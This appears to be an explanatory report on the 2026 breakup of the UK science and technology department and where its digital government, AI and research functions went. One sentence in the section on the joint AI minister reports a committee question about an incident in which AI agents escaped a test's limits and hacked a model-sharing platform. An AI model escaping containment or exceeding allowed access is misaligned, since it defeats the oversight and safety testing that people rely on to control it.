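# The July 2026 Breakup of DSIT and UK Digital Government

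## What DSIT was and how it came to be abolished

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was a UK government ministry from February 2023 to July 2026. It funded scientific research, made policy for the technology industry and, in its last two years, ran the central teams that build and oversee the government's digital services. Andy Burnham abolished it within two days of becoming prime minister. Its science and innovation work went to the business department. AI policy went to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government departments. The Government Digital Service (GDS), the team behind the government's website, went to the culture department.

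The political head of a UK department is the secretary of state, a minister who normally sits in the Cabinet, decides policy and answers for it in Parliament. The administrative head is the permanent secretary, a civil servant who runs the organisation and is personally accountable to Parliament for how it spends public money. A department also has arm's length bodies, which it funds or oversees without managing them from day to day. DSIT (2026) listed its own in an accounting statement, including UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes research grants, the Met Office, which forecasts the weather, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. The department published the statement on 14 July 2026, a week before it was abolished, and said the arrangements would apply until it issued a revised one.

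Prime ministers decide which departments exist and what each one does. Civil servants call a transfer of responsibilities, staff and budgets between departments a machinery of government change, and it can happen very fast. In *Machinery of Government* (2025), a written statement to Parliament on 3 June, Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer, moved government cyber security from the Cabinet Office to DSIT with immediate effect. The legal transfer of functions follows later. DSIT had been at work for twelve weeks when *Secretaries of State for Energy Security and Net Zero* (2023), the order transferring functions to the new secretaries of state, came into force. DSIT counted four machinery of government changes affecting it in 2025 alone, the last of which gave it responsibility for severe space weather.

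GDS is at the centre of the dispute over digital government. Ministers set it up inside the Cabinet Office in 2011. It builds shared platforms for other public bodies and sets standards for their own digital work. GOV.UK, its single website for government information and services, launched in 2012 and replaced 1,882 separate sites within three years, according to DSIT's *State of digital government review* (2025). GDS built One Login as a single account to replace the 44 different accounts and ways of proving identity that people dealing with public bodies faced in 2021. By October 2024 users had opened more than three million One Login accounts, which worked for an initial 50 services. For its first ten years GDS also ran the spend controls, under which a department needs central approval before it commits large sums to a digital project.

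All this is a small part of the public sector's digital and data work, which cost £26 billion in 2023 and involved about 97,000 people, including contractors. Less than a fifth of the money went on permanent staff, while 55% went to contractors, consultants and outside service providers. Most public bodies build or buy their own technology even where their needs are the same. The NHS's 209 hospital and other secondary care organisations each negotiate and buy their own infrastructure, and more than 320 councils negotiate their own deals with suppliers.

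The results, by DSIT's own account, were poor. Some 47% of central government services had no digital route, and the share of central departments' systems running on outdated technology had risen from 26% to 28% in a year. The central teams had built good products but changed little beyond them, which DSIT attributed to uneven funding, too narrow a focus on central departments and a lack of sustained senior support. The department published these findings six months after it took charge of GDS, when a poor starting point would make any later progress look better. Its headline figure of more than £45 billion a year in savings and productivity gains is an estimate of what full digitisation could yield, and those gains have not been realised. Still, the review drew on more than 500 leaders in 120 public organisations, and DSIT found while compiling it that no one had previously kept comparable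 figures.

### From science ministry to digital centre

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, created DSIT on 7 February 2023 from parts of the business and culture departments. Science had been with business since 2009, according to Times Higher Education's *DSIT's demise need not be a disaster*. The culture department gave up its digital policies and dropped "Digital" from its name. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, judged this one of the rare reorganisations with a clear logic, because it put related policy areas together and gave them more attention. GDS stayed in the Cabinet Office, where it had always been, for another 17 months.

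Labour won the general election of July 2024, and on 8 July DSIT announced that it would take in three teams from the Cabinet Office: the Government Digital Service (GDS); the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), which set digital strategy and standards; and the Incubator for AI (i.AI), which builds AI tools for public services. The enlarged department was to be the "digital centre of government", working with other departments and maintaining their digital standards. Ministers wanted the people who build public services to work beside the people who make policy for the technology industry. They also promised the public a single way to log in to government services and fewer obstacles to sharing data between public bodies.

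*A blueprint for modern digital government*, a policy paper published in January 2025, set out the details (Trendall, 2025). It merged CDDO, which had split from GDS in 2021, back into GDS, along with i.AI and the Geospatial Commission, which dealt with location data. GDS regained the spend controls it had lost in 2021 and became responsible for negotiating technology contracts for the entire public sector. A new Service Transformation Team would work on services that cross departmental boundaries. Someone moving home, for example, had to contact ten organisations. A GOV.UK app and a digital wallet would follow within the year, with the driving licence among the wallet's first documents. The blueprint also ended a scheme to bring two-thirds of the 75 most important services up to a "great" standard, on the grounds that deeper redesign mattered more.

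When GDS left the Cabinet Office, which administers rules across government, it lost the means to make other departments comply, as reporters noticed at the launch. Peter Kyle, the first secretary of state to lead the enlarged DSIT, told Trendall's sister publication that GDS could still push reforms through, "but we're doing it a different way". He relied on a group of three senior ministers: himself, Pat McFadden for the Cabinet Office and Darren Jones for the Treasury. That arrangement could last only as long as the ministers kept their jobs and cared about the subject, and both Kyle and Jones left the government on 20 July 2026.

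Digital government was never the bulk of DSIT. Times Higher Education's *DSIT's likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders* (2026) reports that, of the department's £13.9 billion budget for 2025-26, about £8.8 billion went to UKRI and £2.7 billion to European Union programmes. That leaves some £2.4 billion for everything else, including GDS. Kyle and his successor, Liz Kendall, increasingly focused on AI and the harm social media does. GDS gained responsibility for government cyber security in June 2025 as a result of Starmer's statement, but Starmer later took digital identity policy away from the department, and a series of interim officials led its digital work. The digital centre was therefore still new and unsettled when Burnham broke it up.

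### The abolition, day by day

The Financial Times reported on Friday 17 July 2026 that Burnham, then the incoming prime minister, planned to abolish DSIT. ITPro's *UK tech trade associations hit out amidst reports DSIT could be scrapped* relayed the story, saying his advisers meant to move technology policy to a larger business department under Jonathan Reynolds. Computer Weekly also expected Burnham to abolish the department, and to drop Starmer's unpopular plan for a national digital ID. The trade association techUK and the lobby group Startup Coalition published an open letter against abolition that weekend, on Saturday according to The Stack (2026) or Sunday according to ITPro.

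It is less clear who first proposed the breakup. City AM's *'Phenomenal waste of time'* traced the decision to the Cabinet Office and said Burnham's team signed it off afterwards. That account relies on unnamed people familiar with the discussions, and Number 10 and DSIT refused to comment.

Burnham took office on Monday 20 July. Kendall and the science minister, Patrick Vallance, left the government that day, and Downing Street confirmed that there would be no stand-alone science department, according to Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026). One reason accounts differ over the date is that this article was updated the next day, and The Stack added the confirmation to its own story at 9.40 on Tuesday morning. The government's list of new ministers, *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), is firmer evidence. It was published on 20 July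 and already gave Reynolds the title of Secretary of State for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. He took the oath under that title a day later, according to the Privy Council's *Jonathan Reynolds sworn Secretary of State for Business Innovation Science and Trade* (2026).

Baroness Smith of Basildon, the leader of the House of Lords, informed Parliament of the changes in a written statement on Burnham's behalf on the afternoon of Tuesday 21 July. She wrote that they would take practical effect "from today" where possible (quoted in Markson, 2026, *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*). This is the best single date for the abolition because Parliament learned of the prime minister's decision that day and he meant it to apply from then.

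Even then, the fate of GDS took some hours to emerge. Around midday, Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (2026) reported that the culture department was getting "digital" back, but left open where GDS would go. (DBT was the Department for Business and Trade; DCMS is the culture department, now the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.) On 21 July, according to the Lords Whips' *Oral Questions* (2026), Lord Clement-Jones used a private notice question, the House of Lords' procedure for urgent matters, to ask what the abolition meant for the government's AI testing institute, its AI investment fund, GDS and UKRI. Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent replied for the government that GDS would go to DCMS.

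The Cabinet Office published the arrangements on GOV.UK on Wednesday 22 July in a fact sheet titled *Machinery of Government changes*. The fact sheet does not use the word "abolish" and says that DSIT's functions would be "redistributed". That word is more accurate than "merger", which many headlines used, because the business department received only part of DSIT. The government revised the page on 27 July to shorten the new business department's acronym from DBIST to BIST, so the first reports use the longer form.

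On the morning the fact sheet was published, the House of Commons committee that scrutinises the business department published a letter to Reynolds (Business and Trade Committee, *Letter to the Secretary of State relating to recent changes*, 2026). The committee welcomed him back and asked for up-to-date information on his department's remit and budget as early as possible. It also asked where the department's headquarters would be, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that tracks parliamentary papers.

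### The question Computer Weekly asked

Computer Weekly covered the breakup in three pieces on 22 and 23 July. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* reported the exchange with Baroness Anderson. In *Digital downgrade*, the publication's editor called the changes a backward step but conceded that DSIT had never worked as a coherent department. An analysis, *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?*, left open whether the breakup would end the effort to reform government through technology or prove to be a reset from which digital government "emerges stronger".

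The analysis used the word "recover" without a clear baseline. Computer Weekly described DSIT as set up in 2023 to be the centre of technology for government, but the department acquired that role only when Labour moved GDS into it, so the arrangement that ended in July 2026 was two years old. That arrangement was meant to repair a system that DSIT itself had judged to be in bad shape, so a return to the condition of early July 2026 would be a low bar. It is more useful to ask whether the services, standards and controls in the 2025 blueprint advance faster or slower under their new owners than they would have done under DSIT, though this is harder to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened under DSIT.

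The Institute for Government pointed out that most of the reorganisation restores the pre-2023 arrangement, with science back under business and telecoms policy back under culture. Moving GDS to DCMS, however, is new. Before DSIT, GDS had only ever been in the Cabinet Office, although City AM described it as "returning" to DCMS.

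## Where each digital function went

The broad division was public within three days of Burnham taking office, with GDS going to DCMS, AI policy to the Cabinet Office, and research funding to the renamed business department, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). Parliament waited seven weeks for the details, and even then ministers had not decided where to place a few functions.

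### How the list became public

The fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*, described the changes in broad terms. It gave DCMS telecoms, media, GDS, online safety and the response to disinformation. The Cabinet Office was to get AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models for serious risks. The part on BIST was vaguer, promising innovative firms support from "foundational research" through to expansion but naming none of the agencies that DSIT had funded. The fact sheet did not mention cyber security or digital skills.

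Computer Weekly filled many of these gaps the same week from an internal document, which DSIT confirmed. Under it, DCMS would get cyber security, digital identity, digital inclusion and digital infrastructure, as well as GDS with its product teams and digital transformation group. BIST would get the UK Space Agency, the Office for Life Sciences, the national technology adviser and the chief scientific adviser. It would also sponsor (fund and oversee) several public bodies, including UKRI, the Met Office, the Intellectual Property Office and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs high-risk research.

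MPs were not satisfied with confirmation given to a magazine. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to three secretaries of state: Louise Haigh at the Cabinet Office, Lisa Nandy at DCMS and Jonathan Reynolds at BIST. The committee's *Correspondence from Chair to Cabinet Office* (2026) dates her letter to 3 August, two weeks after Burnham took office. According to Markson's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026), she wrote that the list in the media "remains unconfirmed", and that this worried both her committee and the thousands of civil servants affected. She asked whether the list was accurate, when each team would finish its move, when ministers would get their final portfolios, and whether digital infrastructure and online safety would still have dedicated ministers. She set a deadline of 21 August.

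The reply, a joint letter from Haigh, Reynolds and Nandy, came 18 days late. It is dated 8 September, and the committee published it the next day on a web page also titled *Machinery of Government changes*. The fullest press account is by Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*. The ministers divided DSIT's work between the three departments in much more detail than the fact sheet had, but admitted that a "small number of policy areas" had not yet been assigned to a department and that some staff did not yet know where they would work. MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026) adds that some corporate functions were also unsettled, and that ministers expected to finish by the end of September. It is unclear whether they did.

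The best evidence for any one department is DCMS's *Senior Management Structure (Interim)* (2026), a chart that the department drew up in September. It lists teams and the officials who run them, so it describes an organisation already at work, whereas the July documents described a plan. Every digital area that the internal document assigned to DCMS has a team on the chart, so the list that Onwurah could not get ministers to confirm in August was right, at least for DCMS. The evidence for BIST is less complete. Letters from ministers confirm that it sponsors UKRI and ARIA, but the evidence for where the Met Office and the Intellectual Property Office went comes from the internal document.

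The table combines these records.

| Function | Before the breakup | Now | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDS, with its product and transformation groups | DSIT | DCMS | *Machinery of Government changes*; Computer Weekly; DCMS |
| Cyber security, including the government's own | DSIT | DCMS | Computer Weekly; Koopman; DCMS |
| Policy on digital identity | Cabinet Office | DCMS | *Machinery of Government changes*; DCMS |
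| Digital inclusion and skills | DSIT | DCMS | Computer Weekly; DCMS |
| Telecoms and broadband | DSIT | DCMS | *Machinery of Government changes*; Koopman; DCMS |
| Online safety and disinformation | DSIT | DCMS | *Machinery of Government changes*; DCMS |
| Responsibility for Ofcom and the Information Commission | DSIT | DCMS | DCMS |
| AI strategy | DSIT | Cabinet Office, with a new AI Taskforce | *Machinery of Government changes*; MLex |
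| AI adoption in the civil service | DSIT | Cabinet Office | *Machinery of Government changes*; Koopman |
| AI Security Institute | DSIT | Cabinet Office | *Machinery of Government changes*; Koopman |
| AI Economics Institute | DSIT and the Treasury | Prime minister's office and the Treasury | Koopman |
| AI growth, investment and infrastructure | DSIT | BIST | Koopman; MLex |
| Sovereign AI Unit | DSIT | BIST | City AM |
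| Semiconductors, quantum technology and robotics | DSIT | BIST | Koopman |
| Sponsorship of UKRI, ARIA and the Met Office | DSIT | BIST | Computer Weekly |
| National technology adviser | DSIT | BIST | Computer Weekly |

### DCMS and its three digital groups

Nandy is secretary of state at DCMS, and Susannah Storey is permanent secretary. Storey also replaced Emran Mian, her counterpart at DSIT, as head of the digital and data profession, which consists of civil servants across government who work in digital, data and technology jobs. *DCMS perm sec Susannah Storey becomes head of digital and data profession* (Markson, 2026) reported the appointment on 4 August and confirmed that the profession had moved to DCMS along with GDS.

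Ian Murray is a minister of state under Nandy. Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* wrongly described DCMS as "led by" Murray, and listed the department's new responsibilities as digital foundations, digital transformation, digital inclusion and skills, information resilience, and online harms. *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, from BCS, the professional body for people who work in IT, gives the same list plus digital identity. If Murray is responsible for everything on that list, digital infrastructure and online safety do have a minister, though one with several other duties. That would partly answer Onwurah's last question.

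On the September chart, three of the department's five directors general, the rank below permanent secretary, run digital groups. Of these groups, Sarah Connolly's Digital Foundations is the closest to DCMS's earlier work, since much of it covers policy that DCMS handled before 2023. She oversees digital infrastructure, digital inclusion and skills, cyber security policy, digital identity, and a team for security and online harms. She also oversees Building Digital UK, which subsidises broadband in places that commercial networks would not otherwise reach, and the Government Cyber Unit, which deals with the government's own defences.

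GDS has two directors general. Christine Bellamy runs Digital Products, which builds and operates what the public uses. Her teams cover GOV.UK, One Login and credentials, user accounts, and the engineering that keeps these platforms running and secure. Emily Middleton runs Digital Transformation, which deals mainly with the rest of government. Her group includes the government's chief technology officer, chief data officer and chief AI officer, along with teams for technology buying and for digital strategy and assurance. Another team, CustomerFirst, works on how public bodies treat the people who use them. The chart doesn't list the spend controls, but they most likely sit with the strategy and assurance team.

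This layout brought One Login and digital identity policy together in DCMS, though under different directors general. Before July 2026, GDS ran One Login from DSIT, while the Cabinet Office was in charge of digital identity policy. Both functions are now in DCMS whatever happens to Starmer's digital ID scheme. In Computer Weekly's internal document, digital identity was among the work leaving DSIT, while in the fact sheet the policy came from the Cabinet Office. DSIT probably kept some identity work after it lost the policy lead, which would make both sources right.

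It is less clear where AI went. The chief AI officer works under Middleton at DCMS, but the Cabinet Office leads on AI adoption in the civil service. Another DCMS team covers both the creative industries and AI. The chart also shows a Next Gen Technology team, though its name does not show how its work differs from BIST's work on quantum technology and robotics. The Incubator for AI, part of GDS since 2025, is not listed under its own name on the chart or in the fact sheet. It may be in one of Middleton's teams, or it may be moving to the Cabinet Office.

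DCMS's corporate functions were still only partly merged in September. Andrew Pattison was chief operating officer for the former DCMS, and the equivalent post for the former DSIT was vacant. Each half had its own personnel team, but strategy, analysis, communications and legal advice already served both.

DCMS also became responsible for Ofcom, which regulates broadcasting and telecoms and enforces the online safety rules, and for the Information Commission, the data protection regulator that was until recently the Information Commissioner's Office. Both answer directly to Parliament, so Nandy cannot run them as she can her officials, but she appoints Ofcom's chair and most of its non-executive board members. In July, Privacy Laws & Business did not yet know which department would take on the Information Commission.

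The breakup returned telecoms policy to DCMS, along with the word "digital", which had been in the department's name from July 2017 to February 2023. Several headlines presented the whole change as a return, among them Civil Service World's "gives 'digital' back to DCMS", but the "long-time home" of GDS was the Cabinet Office, according to Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*. Government cyber security had also been in the Cabinet Office until it moved to DSIT only 13 months earlier, and digital identity policy came to DCMS directly from the Cabinet Office. These are some of the most operational parts of the new DCMS, and the culture department of 2022 had no experience of running GDS or of defending other departments' systems.

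### Research and industry at BIST

Reynolds's department, BIST, took over UKRI, which accounted for well over half of DSIT's budget. City AM reported that science policy and the Sovereign AI Fund would also move there. Computer Weekly calls the fund the Sovereign AI Unit and puts its value at £500 million. By September BIST was also responsible for AI growth and infrastructure, semiconductors, quantum technology and robotics.

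An early exchange of letters shows how the division works. On 15 July, five days before Burnham took office, Onwurah's committee wrote to Kendall and Mian at DSIT, partly about changes that UKRI had made to the published minutes of one of its research councils. Kendall then left the government and the subject matter was split between two departments, so the reply needed the signatures of two secretaries of state. Nandy and Reynolds (2026) answered jointly on 9 September, eight weeks after the committee wrote, and stated that BIST had taken over sponsorship of UKRI. Summer holidays and the change of prime minister would have slowed any reply.

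### AI at the Cabinet Office, and a minister with two departments

The fact sheet divided AI work at the centre of government between two overlapping organisations. Burnham created the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet (OPMC) to hold Number 10 and the core Cabinet Office functions that serve him and his ministers. Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary and most senior civil servant, leads it. A new AI Taskforce in the OPMC would set the government's overall strategy with the help of a prime ministerial adviser on AI, while the Cabinet Office would lead on AI adoption and take the AI Security Institute. According to Koopman's account of the joint letter, both adoption and the institute belonged to the OPMC by September. Because the OPMC is largely made out of the Cabinet Office, this difference matters less than it seems, but it makes it harder to tell which officials are responsible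 for what.

On 24 July the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) named Patrick Vallance as the taskforce's chair, four days after he left the government as science minister. The AI Economics Institute, which studies how AI affects productivity, jobs and incomes, was previously a joint unit of the Treasury and DSIT, as *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* describes. The prime minister's office has replaced DSIT as the Treasury's partner in the unit.

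Haigh is the senior minister at the Cabinet Office. *Ministerial Appointments* lists three titles for her, including Minister for the Cabinet Office. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, works in both the Cabinet Office and BIST, according to Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to 'fundamental policy redesign'*. He had been a junior minister at DSIT since September 2025, and in July Burnham promoted him to minister of state with the right to attend Cabinet.

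The post is joint because ministers split responsibility for AI between two departments. The Cabinet Office has strategy, safety testing and adoption by the civil service, while BIST has investment and infrastructure. Narayan therefore reports to two secretaries of state, Haigh and Reynolds, who have separate officials and budgets. If they disagree, he can relay their arguments but cannot settle the dispute.

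In two pieces of correspondence, Narayan dealt with AI regulation for the Cabinet Office and AI economics for BIST, which gives some idea of how he divides the work. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote from the Cabinet Office about AI regulation, in reply to a letter from Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee that scrutinises BIST. On 26 October he answered a written question for BIST from Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, who had asked what evidence supported the government's statement that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030. Narayan replied, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the figure came from a 2023 report that Google had commissioned. The government's own more recent estimate was £55 billion to £140 billion in 2030.

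The joint post does not cover everything that DSIT held together. Before July a single secretary of state was responsible for both ARIA and the AI Security Institute. On 4 September Onwurah wrote to Narayan at both departments (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The letter asked about the government's response to a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also asked whether Matt Clifford could remain chair of ARIA while working for the AI company Anthropic. McDonald (2026), the science minister at BIST, who also has a post at the health department, answered the question about Clifford on 18 September because BIST sponsors ARIA. By then Clifford had resigned. McDonald left the AI safety questions for Narayan to answer separately.

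### The legal transfer

Officials can change departments in a day, but some legal powers take longer to transfer. Many Acts of Parliament give a power simply to "the Secretary of State", and any of the secretaries of state can use it. If an Act names a particular one, the government needs a transfer of functions order to move the power, which is a piece of secondary legislation under the Ministers of the Crown Act 1975. Even a change of title can require an order. When the culture department lost "Digital" from its name in 2023, *The Secretaries of State for Energy Security and Net Zero* had to move powers over the trustees of the Imperial War Museum from the secretary of state with the old title to the one with the new title, though the department had kept the museum throughout.

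Burnham's government covered the gap on 21 July, the first day of the changes. Nandy made a solemn affirmation, the non-religious equivalent of an oath, before the King at a meeting of the Privy Council, the body through which ministers formally take office. The record from the Privy Council (2026) gives her new title, followed in brackets by two existing offices: culture, media and sport, and science, innovation and technology. This seems to mean that she legally holds both offices until an order reorganises them. If so, any power that an Act gives by name to the science and technology secretary belongs to Nandy for now, even where Reynolds or Haigh runs the policy.

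There is no sign so far of a transfer of functions order for the 2026 changes, although one may be in preparation. Such an order would be slow by recent standards. The culture department added "Digital" to its name in July 2017, and *The Transfer of Functions* (2017) followed on 11 October. The 2023 order took effect twelve weeks after Sunak created DSIT; twelve weeks from 21 July 2026 ended on 13 October. The delay need not hold up daily work, since Nandy can act for the old office in the meantime.

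### The committees

Parliament reorganised its select committees in September. According to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026), the Commons was due on 14 September to expand Byrne's committee to match BIST and to turn Onwurah's into a Science and Technology Committee, whose official remit would cover only the Government Office for Science, as it had before 2023. Onwurah's committee had published the ministers' joint letter on 9 September. It went ahead with a hearing on the closure of DSIT on 15 September, but most of the functions on the list it had asked for were no longer in its official remit.

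Burnham had also just cut the number of Cabinet committees, the groups of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government, from twelve to seven. He abolished the digital and technology committee, whose job had included "driving decision-making on digital transformation across government". No remaining Cabinet committee has a specific brief for science or technology.

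## The government's case for the breakup

Burnham's ministers explained the breakup in Baroness Smith's written statement, the fact sheet and Baroness Anderson's answers to Lord Clement-Jones's urgent question (Hansard, *Lords Chamber*, 2026). Only peers could question a minister in Parliament on 21 July, because the House of Commons had already risen for the summer. Anderson was answering during a reshuffle and could not discuss appointments, including her own, which may explain some of her vagueness.

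### Technology in every department

Smith's main argument was that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" but underlie all future industry, culture and public services (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). Ministers therefore wanted technology policymakers to work inside the departments responsible for those areas.

Anderson gave peers the government's view that, because science and AI had a ministry of their own, other departments "have not treated them in the way they should be". As evidence, she said that she had been asked at the despatch box at least once a month what AI meant for the Cabinet Office, and that peers had raised new technology even in connection with civil service pensions. This is good evidence that AI now touches every minister's work, but it does not show that DSIT caused other departments to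 neglect it, and she named no department that had done so. Lord Waldegrave, a former science minister, agreed that science should run through all of government, but he thought DSIT had promoted that idea and that closing it sent the reverse signal.

The argument is most persuasive on research and industry. In *Machinery of Government changes*, ministers promised closer links between innovative firms and two state-owned investors, the British Business Bank and the National Wealth Fund. A Labour peer told Anderson that Britain was brilliant at innovation but "hopeless at adoption", and that foreign investors developed many of its inventions. She agreed, and said the changes would tie research directly to commercial use and jobs. According to City AM, Reynolds made the same case on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme and promised that science would be "at the forefront" of his department.

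Science had also been part of the business department before, from 2009 to 2023. Nick Hillman, who runs the Higher Education Policy Institute and once advised a science minister, wrote in Times Higher Education that it fared rather well there, partly because a big department carries more weight in Cabinet. He disliked the reorganisation and sympathised with its critics, but he thought lasting damage was avoidable if the new ministers understood their brief and had influence with Number 10 and the Treasury. Greg Clark, a former business secretary, was more positive, writing that government "has too many silos" and that reuniting science with business could make both more effective.

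Some early opponents changed their minds within days. Adam Tickell, the vice-chancellor of the University of Birmingham, had warned that universities would be "a small cog" in a large business department, but by 23 July he was "enthusiastic about the future". Times Higher Education's *Editor's note* (2026) attributed such changes to universities falling in line with their new paymasters. Reynolds had also invited university leaders to his first outside engagement. Praise from the Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), a lobby group for research, also warrants caution. CaSE (2026) called joining science and business policy "a fantastic opportunity" in a letter congratulating Reynolds on his appointment.

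Researchers worried mainly that a business department would favour research with quick commercial returns. When Lord Krebs raised this, Anderson replied that UKRI's £9.22 billion in funding for 2026-27 would continue, including the part for curiosity-driven work. This commitment is clear but covers only one financial year.

Chi Onwurah, whose committee oversaw DSIT, also accepted the principle. She told Markson that embedding these subjects across government "has merit", but warned that the policies could fragment and slip down the agenda. According to Howse and Figueiredo (2026), in *What will the UK tech ministry's abolition mean for policy and regulation?*, supporters thought the new structure could "eventually" produce a more joined-up approach.

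Ministers did not claim in the fact sheet that closing DSIT would save money. That disappointed at least one natural supporter, the former Conservative Cabinet minister John Redwood. In *The abolition of a department*, Redwood (2026) offered "one cheer" for its closure and predicted that its tasks and posts would reappear elsewhere.

### AI led from the centre

For AI, ministers made almost the reverse argument. They moved AI strategy and adoption towards the prime minister, and Smith justified this by "the urgency of delivering that transformation", Markson reported. The two positions are compatible if departments apply the technology while the centre sets priorities and settles disputes between them. Philip Torr, an engineering professor at Oxford, supported the change. He told the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' reactions for journalists, that only the centre of government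 can make the trade-offs involved in the big decisions on AI.

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, defended the whole design better than any minister did. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to closure of DSIT*, he argued that Starmer had made DSIT a "department of pervasiveness", responsible for something that affects everyone else's work, and that this is hard for any single ministry. Burnham had spread the responsibility across departments and put the co-ordination in Cabinet. Lawrence called that sensible and said its success would depend on execution.

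The co-ordinator is Kanishka Narayan, and much of the outside praise was for his promotion. Donna Phillips, who chairs the Royal Statistical Society's AI taskforce, welcomed the decision to keep an experienced minister in the post. Narayan can concentrate on AI, but he attends Cabinet without being a full member. Until July, Liz Kendall, a secretary of state and full Cabinet member, represented AI alongside science, digital government and online safety.

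Peers pressed Anderson on how this would work. Lord Tarassenko said that such reorganisations take about 12 months, long enough for three generations of the most advanced AI models, and asked whether the AI Security Institute and the sovereign AI fund could keep up their momentum. Anderson pointed to the new minister in Cabinet but did not address the delay. Another peer asked who owned AI policy when BIST, the Cabinet Office and Narayan all had a part in it. Anderson answered that Narayan would have "co-ordination and ownership" of it, with support from the AI Taskforce. Her answer was clear, but Narayan does not run either of the departments involved. Ball noted that the Institute for Government was among those who doubted the practicalities.

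Clement-Jones had asked which single department would own AI safety and regulation. Anderson later said where the AI Security Institute would go, but she did not say which department would own regulation.

### Telecoms, media and online safety

Ministers argued for the enlarged DCMS partly on the basis of how people now get news and entertainment. They wrote in the fact sheet that the traditional boundaries between print, broadcasting and social media "have dissolved", so one department should oversee telecoms, media and online safety. They added that the same department would now handle online safety and youth policy, which DCMS already had.

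This is the strongest of the official arguments, because a single regulator, Ofcom, already dealt with all three subjects. DCMS and DSIT shared oversight of Ofcom until July, when DCMS took over all of it. The arrangement also has an early practical use, since DCMS must take the government's proposed social media ban for teenagers through Parliament.

The change also put AI and online safety in different departments, although much of what people see online now comes from AI systems or reaches them through one. Narayan, who had been minister for both at DSIT, kept AI.

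### DSIT's record

Ministers mostly left it to others to argue that DSIT was failing. Labour had been running the department for two years, and Narayan and Ian Murray, who had both spoken for its work, were staying in government with similar briefs. Anderson went no further than saying that a separate department had let others neglect science and AI.

Much of the evidence that could support the breakup comes from people who opposed it. A Computer Weekly editorial that called the changes a backward step reported that, at one point, five of the eight members of DSIT's management team with digital responsibilities were "interim". The editor described the department as a "mish-mash of teams and groups" and its political leadership as poor. He wrote that Kendall had seen the job as a demotion and, citing unnamed industry insiders, that she had never engaged with it.

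The search for a government chief digital officer, a single official to lead digital work across all departments, went on for six years. *Government scraps cross-department chief digital officer role* (Trendall, 2025) traces it to 2019, when the government announced a similar post and failed twice to fill it. In 2021 the government gave many of the duties to Joanna Davinson, the Home Office's technology chief, as head of the new CDDO. Mike Potter became chief digital officer the following year and left in September 2024 because of ill health. Davinson came out of retirement that December to do the job on a nine-month contract. Ministers had promised an open competition for a permanent successor, but they never appointed one.

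Murray told MPs in late 2025 that there would be no new chief digital officer and that Emran Mian, DSIT's permanent secretary, would lead the work. MPs asked whether Mian, whose career had included housing and education policy, had the right skills. Murray replied that a permanent secretary was better placed to get a "cross-government approach", since the other departments' top officials hold the same rank. The arrangement was a reasonable response to GDS's lack of authority, but it gave a government-wide job to someone already running a department.

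Other senior posts were also unsettled. David Knott, the government's chief technology officer since autumn 2023, left at the end of 2025 for family reasons. The search for his successor had begun in October, with a salary of up to £162,500, and ended with another temporary appointment. Computer Weekly reported that Sonia Patel would join from NHS England in March 2026 on a 12-month contract.

It is unclear how far this supports the breakup, because the recruitment failures of 2019 to 2021 happened while GDS was in the Cabinet Office. DSIT inherited the problem and failed to solve it. DCMS now has the same problem, since Storey, like Mian before her, has to lead the digital and data profession while running a department. Emily Middleton's official biography, *Emily Middleton*, lists her as interim director general at DSIT and then at DCMS.

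DSIT also had trouble directing other departments, and the clearest sign was Starmer's handling of digital identity. In October 2025 he gave the Cabinet Office overall responsibility for the digital ID scheme, including policy and legislation, and left DSIT to design and build it. He justified this by calling the scheme a "cross-government priority". DSIT was supposed to be the digital centre of government, so he was in effect conceding that it could not lead a digital project across government.

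The findings of Onwurah's committee, published before Burnham took office, support the government's case against DSIT but point to a different remedy. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026), published on 3 June, concluded that the Cabinet Office should have housed the digital centre from the start. It also found that delays from the 2024 move and shifting priorities had "hamstrung delivery" of the blueprint, as Civil Service World reported. But the MPs thought it unrealistic to reverse the move so late in the parliament. They wanted a chief digital officer at permanent secretary level, according to Beyond the Vote's summary, *Rewiring the state* (2026), and the government's response was due on 20 July, the day Burnham took office.

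Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government, said DSIT had not been an unqualified success, citing low morale, constant restructuring, slow progress and too much deference to American technology companies. Rachel Coldicutt, a technology consultant, expected digital reform to recede under the new arrangement. She told Ball that this "might not be unwelcome" after six years of "absolute breathlessness" about technology, provided someone used the time well.

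### Where the idea came from

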